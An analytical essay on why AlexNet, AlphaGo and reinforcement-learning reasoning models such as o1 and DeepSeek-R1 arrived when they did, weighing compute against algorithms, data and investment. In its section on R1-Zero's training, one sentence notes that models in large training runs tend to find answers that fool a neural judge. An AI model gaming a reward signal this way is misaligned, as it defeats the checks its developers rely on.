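Before ImageNet, most collections of labelled photographs held tens of thousands of images, few enough for a network with 60 million parameters to memorise. By Krizhevsky and colleagues' rough estimate, a label that picks one of 1,000 categories supplies 10 bits of information, so their 1.2 million labels supplied 12 million bits. With 50,000 images, the labels would have supplied half a million. Even 12 million bits is little for 60 million parameters, and the group needed dropout and altered copies of the images to limit overfitting.

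More compute would therefore have been of limited use for this kind of network in 2005. The method's advantage on varied photographs depended on a large dataset, which took a lot of compute to train on. The lag is three years under either budget if measured from 2009, when ImageNet appeared and a desktop could first complete the training run in a month.

ImageNet's makers collected the images from the web and paid online workers to label them, so the dataset depended on the internet and cheap labour as well as on computers. They built it before large convolutional networks had succeeded, so it wasn't a response to that success. The best entry in the first contest, in 2010, used hand-designed features and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. By 2012, the best published method of that kind had lowered the error on the same test to 25.7%, while AlexNet's error was 17.0%.

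AlexNet also used far more compute than these methods. One estimate for a leading hand-designed method, published in 2013, is about 9×10^13 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of AlexNet's compute. Part of AlexNet's margin may come from training on two GPUs for most of a week. It isn't clear that the older methods would have benefited much from a week of training, but we would need a comparison at equal compute to rule out that the extra compute contributed to the margin.

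### The 1989 network with modern techniques

The effects of the training tricks are harder to judge, because the Toronto group used several at once. If the sixfold speed-up from ReLU units carried over to the full network, training without them would have taken about a month on the same cards. Compute prices took about three years to fall by the same factor. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so the method needed more compute, but the network overfitted badly without it. Other refinements helped less. Normalising the units' outputs cut top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring results cut it by 0.3.

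An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separates the effect of better techniques from that of scale more cleanly. In 2022 he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, which had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 pixels square. The original images seem to be lost, so he used a later collection of digits and shrank them to the same size. The original training took three days on a workstation, while his took 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added later techniques one after another, without enlarging the network.

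| Version | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original result | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 4.09% |
| With a modern measure of error to train on | 4.38% |
| And a modern optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | 3.59% |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| And dropout with ReLU units | 1.59% |
| Reproduction with seven times the data, no modern techniques | 2.74% |
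| Both the modern techniques and the extra data | 1.25% |

The techniques cut the number of mistakes by about 60%. Using seven times as much data cut mistakes by a third on its own, and by a further quarter when added to the techniques. Nearly all the gain from the techniques came from the optimiser, the shifted images and dropout. On its own, replacing the old units with ReLU units made little difference at this size.

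This result needed some additional compute, although *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes it as needing none. The best version without extra data made 80 passes through the images, while the original made 23. The 80-pass version would have taken almost 12 days to train in 1989. This was feasible, so a shortage of compute for the final run can't explain why LeCun's group didn't use dropout.

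Compute may still explain why nobody found it. Karpathy knew what to try and saw each result within minutes. A researcher in 1989 would have waited three to 12 days for each attempt, and most attempts would have tested ideas that turned out to be useless. This fits the argument that cheap computing produces new methods by allowing more experiments.

After Karpathy had made these changes, further ones helped little, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. AlexNet's training used about seven million times as much compute as LeCun's, and no one has shown that better training methods could have made up for that difference on photographs. More compute was therefore necessary in a loose sense. The result needed far more than researchers had in 1989, but probably no more than a well-funded group could have had several years before 2012.

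### Progress after 2012

The Toronto group wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Results did improve, but only partly because of better hardware. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fits a model to the accuracy, compute, data and dates of 124 image-recognition systems and divides the gains in accuracy among their causes. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the inputs are changed, so the calculation averages over every possible order.

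| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer (ViT-H/14) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 are much deeper convolutional networks from the years after AlexNet. BiT-L and the Vision Transformer came later and were trained on larger datasets. Better algorithms account for most of the early gains, as we would expect if AlexNet was a crude first version that needed more compute than a refined one. Newer designs later matched its accuracy with 1/44 of the compute.

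These shares are rough. The model assumes that algorithms improved at a constant rate, and the estimated time they took to halve the compute requirement is about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms and compute are also harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Karpathy tried a miniature Vision Transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the convolutional network on the 1989 digits, and couldn't match the older design. Some of the gain that the model attributes to algorithms may therefore have been available only to people with large computers.

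## Case history: why AlphaGo arrived in 2016 and not earlier

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, which in Go means extra stones at the start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

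AlexNet needed a lot of compute for training but very little to label a photograph. AlphaGo needed a lot for play as well.

### Why older search failed at Go

A classic chess program looks several moves ahead and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) notes that a chess player usually has around 50 possible moves, while a Go player has hundreds until late in the game. Looking four moves ahead means considering up to 6 million positions with 50 choices a turn, and up to 8 billion with 300.

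Judging those positions was the harder problem. In chess, a program can tell roughly who is winning by counting the remaining pieces, but counting stones is little help in Go. Programmers instead tried to write down what good players know, and their programs gained almost nothing from faster computers. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) notes that many researchers had concluded that a good function for judging Go positions was impossible to represent or learn.

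In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the designer of the Go program Crazy Stone, got around the problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then plays more of these games starting with the moves that are doing well.

This method benefited from faster computers. In tests by Maddison and colleagues, the search program Pachi won 53% of its games against a fixed opponent with 10,000 playouts per move and 89% with 100,000. By 2011 another such program, Zen, was ranked 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, so Zen played at the level of a very strong amateur. Professionals have their own dan ranks above these.

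### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo adds two neural networks to this search. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes three stages of training:

1. A policy network with 13 layers learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games. For any position, it gives each possible move a probability.
2. The policy network then played against itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the moves that led to wins. According to a passage that Carey quotes from DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, 50 GPUs trained the network for one day on 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in all.
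3. A value network learned from 30 million positions from self-play to estimate the chance of winning. This was the function that many researchers had thought impossible.

During a game, the search explores a growing tree of possible continuations. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who later rebuilt AlphaGo, explains the rule for choosing which branch to explore in a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest score, which in its usual form is

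Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. The policy network gave one move a probability of 40%, and the search has tried it 60 times with an average result of 0.55, so its score is 0.62. Another move has a probability of 10% and an average result of 0.45, but the search has tried it only twice. Its score is 0.78, so the search tries it next. A move to which the policy network gives a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search has never tried it, which lets the search ignore most legal moves.

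When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout, then uses that average to update Q for every move on the path to the position. DeepMind found that the average worked better than either estimate alone.

The self-play in the second stage helped mainly by producing the positions used to train the value network. DeepMind used the policy network from the first stage in the search. It worked better there than the one improved by self-play, possibly because its suggestions were more varied.

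### The same idea in small and large networks

Weak versions of nearly every part existed years before AlphaGo.

| Ingredient | Early version | Version close to AlphaGo's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network that learns to judge positions from self-play | 1994 | 2015 |
| Records of expert games, used to train a network | 2003 | 2014 (160,000 games from KGS) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 2006 |
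| Convolutional network that predicts expert moves | 2008 (about 35% correct) | 2014 (55% correct) |

Ilya Sutskever worked on both move-predicting networks in the last row. In 2008 he and Vinod Nair trained small networks that predicted expert moves about as well as any program of the time but played very badly. He then co-wrote the AlexNet paper, and in 2014 he joined Maddison and colleagues in training a much larger Go network. They wrote that earlier networks for Go had usually been small and "have not exploited recent advances in computational power".

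They also trained networks of several sizes on the same games with the same techniques. Each network then played without search against GNU Go, a traditional program.

| Layers and filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
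| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Judging by the layer sizes, the largest network does about 80 times as much arithmetic per position as the smallest. This is better evidence that compute was necessary than anything in the ImageNet case, because the smallest network used every technique available in 2014 and still lost nearly all its games. However, the second network in the table wins most of its games with only about a third of the largest one's arithmetic.

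Training the largest network took at least 3×10^18 FLOP, about six times AlexNet's total. If each of the 50 GPUs separately made the 25 passes that Maddison and colleagues report, the figure is about 45 times higher. At the price per operation that Epoch AI estimated for AlexNet, the run's share of the hardware cost would have been between about $55 and $2,500 in 2012, which a university could have paid.

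Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, published a similar result in the same month, December 2014. Their network predicted 44% of expert moves and won 86% of its games against GNU Go. The network took four days to train, and they wrote that running time was their main limit, since larger networks nearly always did better. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, the same training on hardware of the same price would have taken 40 days in 2010 and more than a year in 2006.

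A patient university group could have trained a large network to predict Go moves in about 2010, so the lag was about four years. Two groups then did so at nearly the same time, as near-sufficiency predicts, but both cited the recent success of deep networks in image recognition. They may have been responding to AlexNet more than to any change in GPU prices between 2010 and 2014.

### Compute for play

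The network built by Maddison and colleagues couldn't beat the best search programs on its own. It won only 11% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts per move. Combining the network with search was an obvious next step, but the network was slow. One GPU could evaluate about 850 positions a second, while the search ran about 47,000 playouts a second. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while the network evaluated positions, and the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

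In its *Nature* paper, DeepMind measured how much stronger AlphaGo became with more hardware during play. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead predicts winning about 76% of games. Every version in the table had two seconds per move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
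| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written the day before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that hardware explained much of AlphaGo's lead. He pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. He doubted that anyone could have built a superhuman program with the same algorithms 10 or 20 years earlier.

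"Only slightly" seems to understate the gap. DeepMind later rated Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo, roughly 280 points below the one-GPU version of AlphaGo. With that lead, AlphaGo would win about five games in six. However, the two ratings may come from different conditions, and Brundage noted that Zen had improved since DeepMind made its comparison.

More than half of the 987-point gain in the table came from adding the second GPU. With 48 CPUs running the search, a single GPU was probably a bottleneck, and removing it took only one more. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points. This may be why Scientific American wrote that more computing power improved AlphaGo only marginally, while Brundage, using the same data, stressed the gain across the whole range.

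Facebook's program darkfmcts3 is evidence against a purely hardware explanation. It used 64 GPUs in its largest version and reached 5 dan on KGS, an amateur rank. The single-machine version of AlphaGo used eight GPUs, though more CPUs, and won all but one of 500 games against other available programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen.

If the price of computing power fell tenfold every four years, the money for 280 GPUs in 2015 would have bought the equivalent of eight of them in about 2009 and one in about 2005. A rich company that already had the trained networks could therefore have run AlphaGo near its single-machine strength in about 2009. This estimate ignores the CPUs and the difficulty of connecting many older chips, so the true date is probably somewhat later. Still, a lack of compute for playing doesn't seem to have held Google back in the early 2010s.

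Longer thinking time also helped. Brundage extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and Elo to about five minutes of calculation per move and found that AlphaGo might reach Lee's level, around 3,500, without any other improvement. The forecast was in the right direction. DeepMind's later charts put the version that played Lee at about 3,700, though part of the gain came from better networks and a move to 48 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.

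Search continued to improve play in later programs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes a public reimplementation of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, found that doubling the search during play still added about 200 Elo to the final model. The gain came from using more compute during play, without further training.

### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the result came a decade before many experts thought possible. Coulom had expected it to take about another ten years. In January 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, said AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that new algorithms can cause sudden jumps.

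Brundage disputed this. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take at most five years. Brundage also reports that game-AI experts at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

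He had publicly disagreed with Coulom before the result, so his choice of examples may favour his own side. He admits that nobody had surveyed experts properly, that progress slowed after 2011, and that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

Forecasts based on the handicaps in public games depended heavily on the years chosen. In 1998 very strong players could beat programs that started with 25 to 30 extra stones. In 2012 Zen beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap. At that rate, about 1.7 stones a year, programs would have closed the gap in 2014. But Crazy Stone still had four extra stones when it beat another top professional in 2013, and Zen had three when it won a similar game in March 2016. At one stone in four years, programs would have closed the gap in 2028. The forecast of a decade and Yamashita's forecast of four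 years were therefore both reasonable given these results.

These games are a rough measure, since the opponents differed and some knew how to exploit a program's weaknesses. The longest series, in Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), is no better for settling a dispute about a few years. Ratings before the late 2000s are unreliable because programs seldom played in rated tournaments. Grace uses estimates she collected in 2013 to date play above beginner level to before 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By that definition, Yamashita was two years early.

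The trend changed again shortly before AlphaGo became public, because rivals had started to add neural networks. Darkfmcts3 rose by two or three dan within months, and Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Most programs in Yamashita's trend came from small teams using small machines, whereas 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Facebook had one or two people on its program. According to a University of Alberta timeline, Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the AlphaGo project began around that time.

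AlphaGo was therefore ahead of the recent trend, probably by several years. Staff and hardware jumped at the same time as the algorithms, so algorithms alone don't explain the lead, contrary to what Yudkowsky suggested. A forecaster who knew about the neural networks, Google's purchase of DeepMind and the size of the team could have expected a break in the trend, but Go ratings didn't include most of that information.

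### The cost of training later programs

The compute AlphaGo needed for play fell quickly after its first success. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on 4 TPUs, while the version that had played Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and, after three days of training, beat that earlier version by 100 games to none. Silver and Hassabis mainly credit the change in algorithm, in which the network learns to predict the moves its own search selects and the winner of each game.

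Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6×10^23 FLOP, and estimates that the final run cost Google about $3 million and the whole experiment $3 million to $10 million. At public cloud prices, the final run would have cost $35 million. The strongest version trained for 40 days, but within three days AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version that beat Lee. If Carey's figure is for the 40-day run and DeepMind used its hardware evenly, those three days took only about 10^22 FLOP.

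Even this was far more compute than the method required. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero but with about a fiftieth of the compute of comparable systems. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, while ELF OpenGo had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Some of Wu's improvements were general, while others relied on knowledge of Go.

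*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this KataGo run took 513 GPU-days. It would have cost about $25,000 in 2019, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Later versions of KataGo trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, so cheaper training led to stronger programs as well as lower costs.

In 2026, Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a few thousand dollars of rented compute could now do what had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. The main reasons for the drop are cheaper compute and more efficient training. AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $3 million in 2017. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates for recent AI chips, the same compute was about 36 times cheaper nine years later. Jang estimates that KataGo cut the compute needed by a factor of 40. Together, these reduce $3 million to about $2,100. This comparison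 assumes that Jang's program plays about as well as AlphaGo Zero. Language models also wrote much of the code, which saved labour.

KataGo's cost can also be used to estimate how early someone with its methods could have trained a superhuman program. If the price of compute fell tenfold every four years, the same training run would have cost $100,000 in about 2017 and $1 million in about 2013. If it fell at Carey's slower rate for the years before 2018, tenfold every 12 years, the run would already have cost $100,000 in about 2012. Starting from human games, as the original AlphaGo did, would probably have been cheaper still.

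These dates are on the early side because they rely on techniques from 2019, but they still rule out a long hardware overhang for an ordinary university group. For a company willing to spend $10 million on a board game, the four-year rate gives a date of 2009, six or seven years before AlphaGo.

### Hardware, ideas and investment

Ten years passed between Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's match with Lee. For perhaps the first six, until about 2012, training strong enough networks cost more than Go researchers could normally spend. The other four went mostly to ideas and engineering. AlexNet showed in 2012 that large convolutional networks worked, two groups had applied them to Go by the end of 2014, and DeepMind added the value network and the full search in 2015. On this rough division, hardware explains slightly more than half of the wait, and ideas and engineering explain the rest.

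Before 2006, by contrast, Go programs gained little from faster computers, so they lacked a method that could use the extra computation. We can't tell from AlphaGo whether tree search itself could have worked on the machines of the 1990s.

Google's investment in DeepMind shortened the wait. Without DeepMind, the developers of Zen and darkfmcts3 would probably have kept improving their networks, but with small teams and no *Nature* paper to copy. In 2017, a year after that paper appeared, Zen and a program from the Chinese company Tencent could sometimes beat very strong professionals. A reasonable guess is that without Google's money, a program would have beaten a player of Lee's strength between 2018 and 2020, two to four years after AlphaGo did.

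## Case history: reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models

AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most of what a language model writes can't be judged this way, but a computer can check some of it, such as the answer to a maths problem or whether a program passes a set of tests. The results can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and its December version solved 79% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths contest for high-school students. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months before o1, solved 9%.

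The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the fullest account of this kind of training. In January 2025, its model R1 matched o1 on the AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both R1 and R1-Zero, a simpler version that used reinforcement learning alone.

### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and reinforcement learning relies on these differences.

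R1-Zero started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any worked examples of reasoning. Each of its 10,400 training steps went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning first and then giving a result.
2. A program rewarded answers that had the right result and the required format.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16.
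4. It made the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

The algorithm, called GRPO, sets the size of the adjustment for each answer to

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in 16 is right. Then A is about +3.9 for the right answer and −0.26 for each wrong one. If eight of the 16 are right, the values are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a strong push. But if all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group teaches the model nothing.

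The program checks only the result and the format, not the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the answers, because models in large training runs tend to find answers that fool such a network. This choice limited R1-Zero to subjects such as maths, code and logic, where simple rules can check the answers.

### Why the base model has to succeed sometimes

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

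1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

The table applies this to R1-Zero's setting of 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

| Chance of solving a problem in one attempt | Groups that teach something | Useful questions per step, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 5% | 56% | 18 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 32 |

A model that solves 5% of its attempts gets about 35 times as many useful groups as one that solves 0.1%. The compute needed rises steeply but smoothly as p falls, so there is no sharp threshold. Researchers with a weak base model could generate more answers to each question. At p = 0.1%, they would need about 820 answers per question, 51 times as many, for 56% of groups to be useful. They could also train the model on easier problems first. A better base model, easier problems and more compute for reinforcement learning can thus partly substitute for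 one another.

*Wan-R1* (2026) comes close to a direct test of how well reinforcement learning works when a model's initial success rate is near zero. It describes a video-generating model that at first almost never drew a correct path through a maze. Reinforcement learning applied directly to this model gave poor results, but it helped after the model had been trained on correct examples.

Partial credit can lower the threshold, because answers that are all wrong may still earn different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that looks up facts with a search tool. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results, even when success was measured by exact matches. The suggested reason is that rewards varied too little within each group of answers, though the experiments don't establish this.

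Two further problems are harder to solve with more compute. First, the formula treats the answers as independent attempts, but a model may make the same mistake every time. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on 1,200 worked examples of diagnosing failures in AI training runs, then applied 60 steps of GRPO. The GRPO steps brought no detectable gain on similar tasks. Most of the remaining errors were identical from one answer to the next, so many groups of answers probably had little variation for the model to learn from. Applying GRPO directly to the base model raised its score only from 0.311 to 0.314, but that run lasted 15 steps, which is far too short to show much.

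Second, bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and earns a reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training strengthens the correct approach if the base model picks it often enough, but otherwise can strengthen a worse one until the model gets stuck. Having the model generate more answers wouldn't solve this, because the worse approach would keep earning rewards too.

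### From verifiers to o1

The basic ideas were a few years old when o1 appeared. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge solutions to school maths problems, and used it to choose among many attempts. In 2022, a method called STaR had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. STaR thus had most of R1-Zero's training loop more than two years earlier. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these older methods plateaued after a few rounds and did little to help models use longer reasoning.

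The lack of a suitable algorithm doesn't explain the plateau. GRPO, introduced in 2024, is a simplified version of PPO, which was introduced in 2017. It mainly saves memory and computation by removing the additional network that PPO uses to estimate future rewards, which is usually about as large as the model itself. Gandhi and colleagues used PPO in their experiments because it was more stable, and informally they had the impression that different algorithms performed about equally well.

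Researchers also tried plausible ideas that worked less well. DeepSeek tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, in which a value network judged partly written answers. But a language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and it was hard to train the value network well enough to guide the search. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but steps were hard to define and to check. It dropped both ideas in favour of the simpler method. Other groups may also have lost time on ideas like these, in which case the timing of the breakthrough depended partly on ideas as well as compute.

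R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer among many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its base model was already well above the range where useful groups are scarce. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of contest problems, R1-Zero's score rose from about 55% to about 90%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, though DeepSeek never rewarded length. Words such as "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait", which often came before a correction, was rare early in training and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and the score jumped. So part of the improvement depended on enough compute to generate and train on very long answers.

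Generating more text would not have been enough on its own. On problems from 2024 maths contests, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 62%, while GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 25%. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely improved the score. On the AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate answers can't build on one another, whereas R1 can abandon a mistaken approach and try another within the same answer.

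### What the run cost

Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $202,000, or about 4 cents for each of the run's 5.3 million answers. Training R1, which also learned from written examples to make its reasoning more readable, brought the total to $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported this total when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work later in 2025.

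That figure leaves out the base model, which took far more compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

An H800 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, and real programs achieve much less. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero therefore probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to train its base model.

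OpenAI seems to have been in a similar position. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and that a few more such increases would match the compute of the largest training runs. OpenAI could only scale up that quickly because o1's reasoning training had used a small part of the compute available. A shortage of compute for the final reinforcement learning run therefore can't explain why o1 came out in 2024 instead of a year earlier.

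Other groups soon released reasoning models too. The Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024, and it solved 50% of the AIME problems. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. The release of several such models within four months fits the idea that available compute is nearly sufficient for a breakthrough. But all these groups knew from o1 that long reasoning worked, so their models can't count as independent discoveries.

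DeepSeek's researchers may also have learned from OpenAI's models more directly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* mentions press reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs. Guo and colleagues write that they didn't deliberately include such text in the base model's pre-training data, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model's data went up to July 2024, so those answers came from models before o1.

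### Small models that failed and small models that worked

DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters all improved substantially. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, and advise other researchers to use large ones.

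However, another experiment in the same work succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, scored 22.3% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version given ordinary training to follow instructions. Alibaba had released the model in August 2024, so its training data couldn't have included reasoning by o1.

| Model | Training for reasoning | 2024 AIME score |
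|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Imitation of R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |

The imitating models were trained without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek produced mostly with its reasoning models. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Small models can therefore carry out long reasoning, but they have more trouble learning it by trial and error. The first group to discover the method needs more compute than groups that can copy its results.

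Later small models did better on other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports that training on one machine with four GPUs raised the score of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 9% to between 27% and 31% on questions that required searching for facts. The model hadn't trained on six of the seven test sets. But the base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was much newer than those DeepSeek had tried, and looking up facts is a different skill from solving contest maths. The result shows that 7 billion parameters isn't a general minimum, but not that a small model from 2022 would have worked.

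### Compute or reasoning text

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause of such differences by comparing two models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both had to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 gives 32. The models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning each, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

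From the start, Qwen more often checked its results and abandoned attempts that weren't working. Llama seldom did either. To find out whether this was the cause, the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written for Countdown problems. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the examples omitted the reasoning or replaced it with filler of the same length.

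These controls are convincing. They rule out both the extra length and the right answers as the explanation, and leave the habits themselves.

Next, they tried to get the same effect with general maths text. They selected web pages that contained these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. The same amount of maths text without the habits helped little.

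By the same rule of six operations per parameter and token, this additional pre-training took about 1.5×10^17 FLOP, a third of what AlexNet needed in 2012, so Llama's problem was not a lack of compute in its own training. But a much larger model wrote the text, and training that model took a great deal of compute. Researchers in 2022 had no such model. They could have paid people to write the examples, especially since the answers didn't need to be right, but they would have had to know which habits mattered.

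Countdown is one narrow game, and the comparison involves only two small models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) extends the comparison to maths, science and problems about graphs (networks of points and links). Qwen models, which had strong pre-training in maths and science, kept improving for longer in those two subjects and did well on new problems even when training examples were scarce or some rewards were wrong. On graph problems they levelled off quickly and generalised badly, as Llama models did in all three subjects. The same Qwen models, with the same total training compute, succeeded in two subjects and failed in the third, so the difference seems to come from what they had read in each subject.

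The Qwen models also improved when rewards were calculated from their own outputs instead of the correct answers. Some of the gain must therefore come from making existing useful behaviours more frequent, with little new information from the rewards. Experiments on Qwen models may thus overstate how much reinforcement learning would improve a model without those behaviours.

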